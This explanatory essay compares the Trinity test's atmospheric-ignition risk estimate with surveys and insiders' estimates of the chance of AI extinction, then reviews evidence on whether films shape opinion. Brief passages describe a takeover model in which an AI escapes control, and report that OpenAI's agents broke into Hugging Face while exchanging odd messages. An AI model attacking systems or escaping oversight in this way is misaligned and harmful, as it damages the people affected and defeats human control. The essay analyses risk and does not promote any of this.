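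The margin of energy losses over gains shrinks as the air gets hotter. At roughly a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only about twice the gains, which the physicists found disquieting. But the bombs of the time could not come close to heating enough air to that temperature. By the report's figures, that would have required more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium to fission completely, with all the energy going into the air, and the Trinity device contained a few kilograms. With far larger bombs, the air would also cool faster, because light leaving a big ball of hot air picks up extra energy from the electrons it hits on the way out.

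The physicists were not equally confident of this. Soon after the war, Time reported, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely". Decades later, Horgan asked him whether he had been completely certain before the test, and Bethe said yes, as Horgan recounts in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. His only worry had been that the initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. LA-602 is more cautious. It concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments make further work highly desirable.

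"Near zero" is a fair summary of what the physicists believed, but a safety factor of two is not a probability. Converting it to one would require an estimate of how likely the calculation was to be wrong by more than a factor of two, and the report doesn't include one.

### Three in a million, or one in three million?

The only precise odds come from Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, as reported by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for The American Weekly in 1959. Compton told her that igniting the atmosphere would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

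Drawing on Buck's article, Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance of disaster below three in a million. Horgan writes that Compton "allegedly" said he approved the test after calculating the odds as "slightly less" than one in three million. The first figure, a limit on the risk Compton would accept, is nine times the second, an estimate of the risk. A ratio like the one in LA-602 would not by itself have given him either number.

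Compton's remark about the Nazis seems to rule out taking any chance, yet in both versions he accepted a small one. He may have meant that a risk below some level can be ignored. The others on the project seem to have taken a similar view without specifying a level.

In Nolan's film, Oppenheimer takes the frightening calculation to Albert Einstein, though he really consulted Compton. The change makes for a better scene, but it removes the one person in the story who reportedly said how much risk was too much.

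### What do AI researchers say when somebody asks?

Tegmark's claim that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more rests on a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part. In one question, respondents had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

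The median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% chance, and 48% gave it at least a 10% chance, so Tegmark's "half" is close enough. But he described the outcome as human extinction, which was only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A respondent might also count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as extremely bad. In addition, only about a sixth of the people asked responded.

The next survey, in October 2023, was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents and questions nearly identical to those of earlier rounds. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial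 intelligence at 10%* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Even without the most extreme 10% of answers, the range was 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts collected the latest results in December 2024, and they came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in Hungarian, describes the survey. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the replies. The median for the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

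The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median that far. The answers also predate the events that alarmed people in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers at the most advanced companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

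Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the group's methods, covers four versions of the question, of which three had a median answer of 5% and one had 10%. The version with the 10% median asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Different respondents saw different versions, so individuals need not have contradicted themselves, but a group with a settled view would not give such inconsistent answers.

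Their forecasts of when AI will arrive are even less consistent. In the latest round, respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later, though the two achievements sound nearly the same.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a different criticism, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. This may be partly right, since respondents who would never have brought up extinction have to put a number on it. The article also points to the influence of effective altruism on the debate. Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. These results are compatible, since someone can think that AI has a 5% chance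 of ending civilisation and still worry mostly about fake videos.

Respondents were also split on what speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. A much larger share, 72%, wanted more research on AI safety.

The 10% figure is now common enough to reinforce itself. Kauk put the general question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%, with nearly all of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. Language models learn from what people write, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models probably repeat published estimates. A reader who asks a chatbot for an independent opinion may well get the AI Impacts survey's figure, without the wide disagreement the survey found.

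### The insiders' figures

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several people who work on AI gave much more personal estimates. These estimates are hard to compare because each is for a slightly different event.

| Person | Estimate | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within the next decade | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade | None reported |
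| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported | None reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These are all estimates of the chance of human extinction alone, while the surveys also include "disempowerment". Irving's and Williams's figures are in the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Williams's figure is the highest, but it is a forecast for a world in which nobody does anything, so he could also expect governments to act and the real risk to be far lower. Hinton's is in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, which also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

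Some people preferred not to give a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That wording may be more honest than a number, but a listener can't tell whether he means 2% or 40%.

The press sometimes changed what the numbers meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which cuts the time by more than half. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives a probability that AI "could" kill all humans, which almost everyone agrees is conceivable, whereas Hubinger was estimating the chance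 that it will.

The insiders are not a fair sample either. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Nanda called his own 10% absurdly high, meaning that nobody should accept such a risk. A more worried group can give a higher average. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

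People who work on AI safety may give high figures because they understand the danger better than others do, or they may have chosen the work because they were already worried. Each explanation probably applies to some of them, but we can't work out the proportions from the figures.

### Why nobody can calculate it

LA-602 had two advantages that no estimate for AI has. Physicists already understood how hot matter gives off radiation, and where they lacked a measurement, they could assume the worst plausible value and still get a reassuring answer.

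A similar calculation for AI might break the disaster into four steps: someone builds a sufficiently capable system, the system has dangerous aims, it escapes control, and people fail to recover. These steps are only an illustration, but any such calculation needs something like them. If each step has a 56% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 10%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 30% each it is below 1%. Moderate disagreements about every step therefore lead to a very large disagreement about the result.

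Worst-case assumptions don't help with AI either, because assuming that every step happens makes the probability of disaster 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky believes something close to that about superhuman AI built with present methods, and International Business Times notes that he rejects polite percentages. The most optimistic assumption about any one step, that it can't happen, makes the probability zero. The physicists still had a margin of safety under pessimistic assumptions, whereas the answer for AI depends almost entirely on which assumptions one finds believable.

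*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes. It places the greatest uncertainty in the step to permanent outcomes. The attack on Hugging Face falls in the first category. It is reasonable to raise one's estimate of the risk because of the attack, but nobody has a formula for how much.

The estimates for AI can't be checked against repeated experience. A weather forecaster who says 10% every day soon finds out whether it rains on one day in ten. Humanity can go extinct only once, and if it survives, someone who said 10% can still claim to have been right. A partial substitute is to check how well people forecast smaller things. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, practised forecasters and the public for specific predictions and measures their accuracy over time, according to a Greek summary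 of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Accurate forecasts of next year's AI revenues would be some reason to trust a person's judgement about AI, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of the chance of extinction.

People with good forecasting records disagree about this risk too. Kauk notes that superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate at predicting world events, differ from experts by roughly a factor of ten. In one tournament for both groups, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding people who answered exactly zero. The low end of that range is smaller than the risk that Compton supposedly accepted.

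In 2025, the press reported a proposal by Tegmark and several colleagues that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. A company would have to estimate steps like the four above, mostly by judgement. The calculation could still be useful if the company had to publish its assumptions, because outsiders could then dispute a particular step instead of a single number.

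### Multiplying by everyone on Earth

A common way to compare risks is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. The result is the number of expected deaths, which is the average one would get if the same gamble could be repeated many times. Taking the higher version of Compton's figure and a world population of 2.3 billion in 1945, and 10% of today's 8.2 billion, gives:

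```
1945:   0.000003 x 2.3 billion = 6,900 expected deaths
Today:  0.10     x 8.2 billion = 820 million expected deaths
```

On these figures, the chance of disaster from AI is more than 100,000 times higher than it was at Trinity. An advocate could fairly ask why anyone shocked by the scene between Groves and Oppenheimer is calm about AI.

But the difference in population accounts for less than a factor of four in that comparison, and the rest comes from the two probabilities. If Compton meant one in three million, the first result falls to about 770. If we use the lowest estimate from the forecasting tournament instead of 10%, the second falls from 820 million to fewer than 8,000, roughly the same as the original figure for 1945. With the tournament's 37%, it rises to about 3 billion. Multiplying a guess by the population doesn't make it more reliable, so a figure like 820 million still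 rests on an opinion, even though it looks like the output of a model.

The 10% can be multiplied by the whole population only if it is the chance that everybody dies. The median from the AI Impacts survey is not that chance, because the question covered permanent disempowerment, in which billions of people might still be alive. Hubinger's and Hinton's figures do refer to everybody dying.

Expected deaths are still useful for showing that a small chance of killing everyone can matter more than a large chance of killing a few thousand. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a thousand, a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate, would still calculate 8.2 million expected deaths. That is a good reason to support precautions, though perhaps not the same ones as Hubinger.

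### What the films do to the numbers

"Don't Look Up" suggests that the danger is certain and that anybody who gives a lower number is lying or foolish. Orlean has no evidence for her 70%, whereas a researcher who puts the risk from AI at 1% may have thought about it carefully. Each further night of observation would also bring Mindy's figure closer to 0% or 100%. Estimates for AI have not converged like that. Even after half a century of research, serious people gave estimates ranging from almost 0% to almost 100%.

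A comet doesn't react to forecasts, either. A government that believed Williams's 70% might act and make the disaster much less likely. If it never happened, people would probably say he had exaggerated.

The joke about 70% does apply to AI, however. A president who believed that a comet had a 70% chance of killing everyone ought to launch the rockets just as quickly as at 99.78%. Orlean's mistake is to treat any remaining doubt as a reason to wait. People can make the same mistake about AI by demanding proof that it will cause extinction before they support outside audits, which are cheap. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would cost much more, so the case for it does depend on whether the chance is 10% or one in a million.

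"Oppenheimer" misleads in another direction, because it shows a risk that physicists could bound by calculation. Theorists worry that the bomb will ignite the atmosphere, they calculate, the general hears that the chance is "near zero", and within seconds of the test everyone can see that the air doesn't burn. Some viewers might conclude that scientists always frighten themselves before a great invention and that things turn out fine. Others might conclude that the scientists gambled recklessly with the world, which is unfair to Bethe, who had strong reasons for his confidence. AI developers have no calculation comparable to LA-602. They also learn less from a successful test of one model than the physicists learned from Trinity, since the next model may be more capable and may behave differently.

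The last scene of "Oppenheimer" does contain a danger comparable in kind to the one from AI. Oppenheimer tells Einstein that they did start a chain reaction, meaning the arms race. No physicist could have calculated the odds of that from the properties of nitrogen, because it depended on what Truman, Stalin and their successors would decide. In 1947, Oppenheimer could have given only an informed opinion on the chance of a nuclear war before the end of the century. Hubinger's 10% estimate for AI is also an informed opinion.

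## Did the comparisons change what people think about AI?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether watching "Oppenheimer" or "Don't Look Up" changed anyone's opinion of AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether people worry more about AI, or want more regulation, after hearing it compared with an atomic bomb or a comet, either. A simple experiment would randomly assign each person to read one of several short texts about AI, perhaps one with Tegmark's asteroid, one with the bomb, one with LeCun's aeroplanes and one with no comparison, and then ask everyone the same questions. Researchers would need about 1,600 people for each text to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 50% against 55% support for regulation.

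Without that experiment, the evidence is indirect and consists of polls about AI, studies of how films affected opinion on their own subjects, and experiments with other metaphors.

### The polls of 2023

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In November 2021, 37% of American adults said it did, as did 38% in December 2022. The figure rose to 52% in the next survey, which began on 31 July 2023, ten days after "Oppenheimer" opened.

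The timing alone doesn't show that the film made people worry about AI, because much else had happened since December. ChatGPT, then only weeks old, had become a household name. GPT-4 had come out, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause, Hinton had left Google, and hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement about extinction. Hollywood's actors had gone on strike a week before the film opened, partly over AI. Any of these events, or several together, could have made someone start worrying that spring or summer.

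The film also reached too few people to explain much of the rise. Even if a fifth of American adults had seen it by the time of the survey, surely an overestimate for a film that had been out for two weeks, it would have had to change the minds of 70% of them to raise the national figure by 14 points. That would have been impossible if viewers were like everyone else, because 38% of them would already have been more concerned than excited. If the film had changed the mind of one viewer in ten, the national figure would have risen by two points, too little to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

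"Don't Look Up" came out in December 2021, between two Pew surveys that gave almost the same result. That is decent evidence that the film by itself didn't make many Americans worry about AI. This is unsurprising, since few people applied it to AI before Tegmark's essay in 2023.

### "Oppenheimer" and nuclear weapons

If "Oppenheimer" changed opinions about anything, it would most likely be nuclear weapons. Etienne and colleagues looked for such a change in Italy, where the United States keeps some of its nuclear weapons. They used a survey of 1,003 Italians from April 2023, before the film's release there, and another of 1,095 from September. Of the September respondents, 214 had seen the film, 674 planned to see it, and 207 did not plan to.

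People who had seen the film were 38 years old on average, and 51% had a higher education. Those with no plans to see it were 47 on average, and 27% had a higher education. A simple comparison would therefore have mixed up the film's effect with the effects of age and education. To avoid this, Etienne and colleagues gave more weight to non-viewers who resembled viewers, or matched the two groups person by person. They also used the April survey to estimate how opinion had changed among the kind of people who later saw the film.

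Viewers scored 4% to 8% higher on a seven-point scale of support for arms control negotiations. The film had no reliable effect on whether people wanted the American weapons out of Italy, whether they opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, or whether they would approve of using them.

Even the one positive result is shaky. When the researchers ran the before-and-after comparison in 90 different ways, the effect on arms control was positive and statistically significant in 51 of them, and never significantly negative. They also compared people who planned to see the film with people who didn't. Neither group had seen it, so their answers should have been similar after adjusting for background, but on arms control they differed significantly in about 35% of the tests. Either the method failed to remove the differences between the groups, or publicity around the film had influenced people who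 hadn't seen it.

"Oppenheimer" never mentions AI, so it seems unlikely to have changed opinion on AI more than opinion on the bomb. Views on AI may have been easier to change, since many people were still forming them in 2023, while people had held their views on the bomb for decades. But viewers would first have had to connect the film to AI themselves or hear someone else do so.

### "Don't Look Up" and the climate

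The two American surveys of the audience for *Don't Look Up* seem to disagree. Marshall and Lu (2022), in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, reported on a national survey with over 2,700 responses by Potential Energy, a climate messaging group. They concluded that watching the film made Democrats 1% and independents 9% more supportive of immediate government action on the climate, but Republicans 15% less supportive. Merry and Payne, in *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people from April and May 2022. They found that among both Republicans and Democrats, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes.

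Both findings could be right, because Republicans who felt mocked by the film are unlikely to have been absorbed in it. But Merry and Payne's result is a correlation, and people who already cared about the climate may have been absorbed more easily. Unless Marshall and Lu's survey assigned people at random to watch the film, their figures could have a similar problem, since the Republicans who chose to watch may not have been typical.

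An article in The Conversation made the more modest claim that "Don't Look Up" was undeniably driving attention to climate change. This is agenda-setting, in which people come to think a topic matters more because they see more coverage of it. A film can do that without persuading anybody to support a policy, and this may be the most that people who use the film as an analogy for AI can hope for.

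Research on other climate films suggests that such effects fade. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, followed people who had seen "The Age of Stupid", a British climate film. They were more concerned and more motivated to act after seeing it, but the increase did not measurably last, and people who intended to act did not always do so. Audiences for such films are also unusual. Howell found that these filmgoers were already very concerned about the climate, and often in touch with campaign groups, before they saw the film. A review of climate content on screen by Albert (2023), a British organisation that works with the film and television industry, similarly found that concern is fairly easy to raise but changes in behaviour are usually short-lived, though a clear call to action helps.

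Two experiments give a little more detail about what kind of story works. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, a British study, tested climate fiction as text, audio and video. It found that videos of people deliberately taking climate action raised donations, while written fiction did no better than scientific information. In *Joy*, McCormick and Aldous randomly assigned 352 Americans to watch one of three clips, none of them from "Don't Look Up", and asked them four weeks later what they had done for the environment. People who reported feeling joy had done more, and so, to a lesser degree, had people who reported fear. People weren't randomly assigned to feel joy, so this doesn't prove that joy caused the action.

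"Don't Look Up" combines fear with humor, but its characters' efforts all fail. On this evidence, a film in which someone stopped the comet might have done more for the cause.

### The film that frightened America

The best-studied film about the end of the world is "The Day After", a television film about a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, and about 100 million people watched, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012).

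Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before it aired and some after. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or armaments, or start a new movement. The only surprise was that President Reagan became more popular, since the film might have been expected to discredit his arms build-up.

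Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects. They interviewed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking less about government policy and more about feelings and expectations. After the film, people thought more about nuclear war, believed they had less chance of surviving one, and were less keen to survive it. They were also less confident that they could help prevent one, but more likely to say they intended to do something.

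Many of these changes appeared in people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this partly to the controversy around the film, which had been in the news for weeks. The publicity could also explain why Crossen and colleagues found so little change, since they took their first measurement on the night the film was shown, after the publicity had already affected people's views.

If the controversy mattered more than the film, the comparisons with AI could have influenced people who saw neither film, through headlines such as the ones that rewrote Nolan's remark. But those people would have picked up the headlines' version of the comparisons.

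"The Day After" can also easily get credit for fears that people already had. In a master's thesis, Powell points out that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were falling by the time of the broadcast. Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that ordinary people's beliefs had changed remarkably little since 1945. People expected a nuclear war to destroy everything, themselves included, and respondents to a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of one in their lifetimes at a third. Yet people seldom worried about it. A mutual freeze on nuclear weapons had 77% support, but most people did nothing to bring it about. Fiske thought this was partly because they didn't expect their actions to have any effect.

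This result counts against the view that the public only needs to understand how bad an AI disaster would be. Americans already expected a nuclear war to kill them, and most still did nothing. But Fiske also found that they pictured it mostly in the abstract and thought more about ruined buildings than dead people, so an advocate could argue that they lacked the kind of images a film provides.

A film might still matter by affecting one powerful person. Reagan saw "The Day After" before the public did, over the objections of his chief of staff. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that Reagan changed course sharply, in both his speeches and his policy, because of the events of that autumn, and counts his seeing the film among them. That leaves open how much the film contributed. Sirota told Shapira a similar story about Reagan and "WarGames". Khong's evidence that analogies shape decisions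 also came from officials, not the public, so a comparison could matter a good deal without affecting poll results.

There is one such story about AI, but it involves a different film. Bruce Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden had watched "Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One", whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David and found more to worry about. Biden signed his executive order on AI that month, though Reed did not say that the film caused it.

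### Does it matter which metaphor people hear?

In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others read that it was a virus infecting the city. Those who read about the beast were more likely than those who read about the virus to propose catching and jailing criminals, and less likely to propose finding the causes and making social reforms. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them.

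Thibodeau and Boroditsky's experiments on crime metaphors are the closest thing to an experiment on the comet and bomb comparisons, and the results of this research have been mixed. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments, adding a version of the crime report with no metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that American opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime, and that the metaphors still had an influence after accounting for the shift. If an effect can disappear when public opinion changes, a 2023 result about AI might not hold in 2026.

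There is some evidence that wording affects opinions about AI. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), researchers described possible rights for AI systems in different styles, first to people recruited online and then to a representative sample of 164 Americans. Indirect statements, such as "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs", won more support for certain rights than explicit statements that AI should have them. However, the study was about rights, not danger, and the researchers varied the phrasing without comparing AI to anything.

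People also have their own metaphors for AI. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues collected over 12,000 responses from Americans over 12 months and sorted the metaphors they gave for AI into 20 main groups. These metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. Those are strong results for a survey, but someone who distrusts AI is likely to choose an unflattering metaphor, so the opinion may well have come before the metaphor.

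The same doubt applies to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which uses a survey to examine whether people see AI mainly as a risk, an opportunity or both. In the survey, the belief that AI will make life easier had the strongest influence on seeing it as an opportunity, and support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought the existing European ones went far enough. People would weigh a comparison with the comet in "Don't Look Up" against what they have learned from using AI.

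### Would more worry mean more regulation?

Advocates who use the two films generally assume that a frightened public will want restrictions. Researchers have begun to study both public fear of AI and support for restricting it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to rate, on seven-point scales, whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, how predictable its consequences are and whether it requires regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine whether perceived risk and trust in government and companies predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. These answers can show which opinions go together, but not whether making people more afraid would increase their support for restrictions.

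The assumption that people who see AI as risky want less of it looks doubtful for weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, reports that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, although the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. Perhaps by "risky" people simply meant that AI was important. If so, they would not necessarily want less of it, and some might want their own army to have it first.

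Americans' opinions of nuclear weapons support the same conclusion. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Oppenheimer Opportunity*, 47% said that the country's nuclear arsenal made it safer and only 9% that it made it less safe, while 63% believed that nuclear weapons had been effective at preventing conflict with other countries. But 58% said they did not know enough to judge how the weapons affected them personally. Smeltz and Weiner (2023), in *Survey*, similarly reported that most Americans knew little about nuclear weapons but wanted to know more.

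When Schallenberg or Nolan compares AI with the bomb, an American who thinks the bomb has kept the peace may hear it as an unintended argument for Karp's position, that America should build the most powerful AI before anyone else does.

### Which films do people think of?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often newspapers have used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" about AI. A count would show how many people might have seen it, but not whether it persuaded them.

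"Oppenheimer" led people to talk about AI in at least one case. In July 2023, a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a podcast on which four New York Times journalists discussed the film. They talked about Oppenheimer himself, the politics of the 1940s and the dangers of AI, but spent little time on the threat from nuclear weapons. This disappointed the writer, who had remembered "The Day After" for 40 years.

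Three years later, in September 2026, three NPR journalists discussed films and the danger from AI in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, after Coxon's resignation. None of them mentioned "Oppenheimer" or "Don't Look Up". The host, Elissa Nadworny, began with "The Terminator" and "The Matrix". Geoff Brumfiel, a science editor, chose "2001: A Space Odyssey" and "Ex Machina", in which a robot wins a young man's trust and uses it to escape. Scott Detrow said he had been thinking about "The Terminator" for about two years.

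Nadworny had asked for films with "killer AI" in them, which ruled out "Oppenheimer" and "Don't Look Up", so this is only weak evidence that people had forgotten the two films. Brumfiel explained his choice of "Ex Machina" by saying that at the end you realise you have no idea what the machine has been thinking. He was reminded of this by the odd messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other while they were breaking into Hugging Face. The other two films lack this parallel with AI, because bombs and comets don't think.

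Brumfiel, who has reported on nuclear weapons, also compared AI with them. He said everyone involved in making them knew it was a bad idea but was afraid that somebody else would do it first. That is roughly the plot of the first half of "Oppenheimer", but he didn't need the film to make the point. He thought AI was a little better than the bomb because the bomb has only one use, while AI can also answer questions about his dog.
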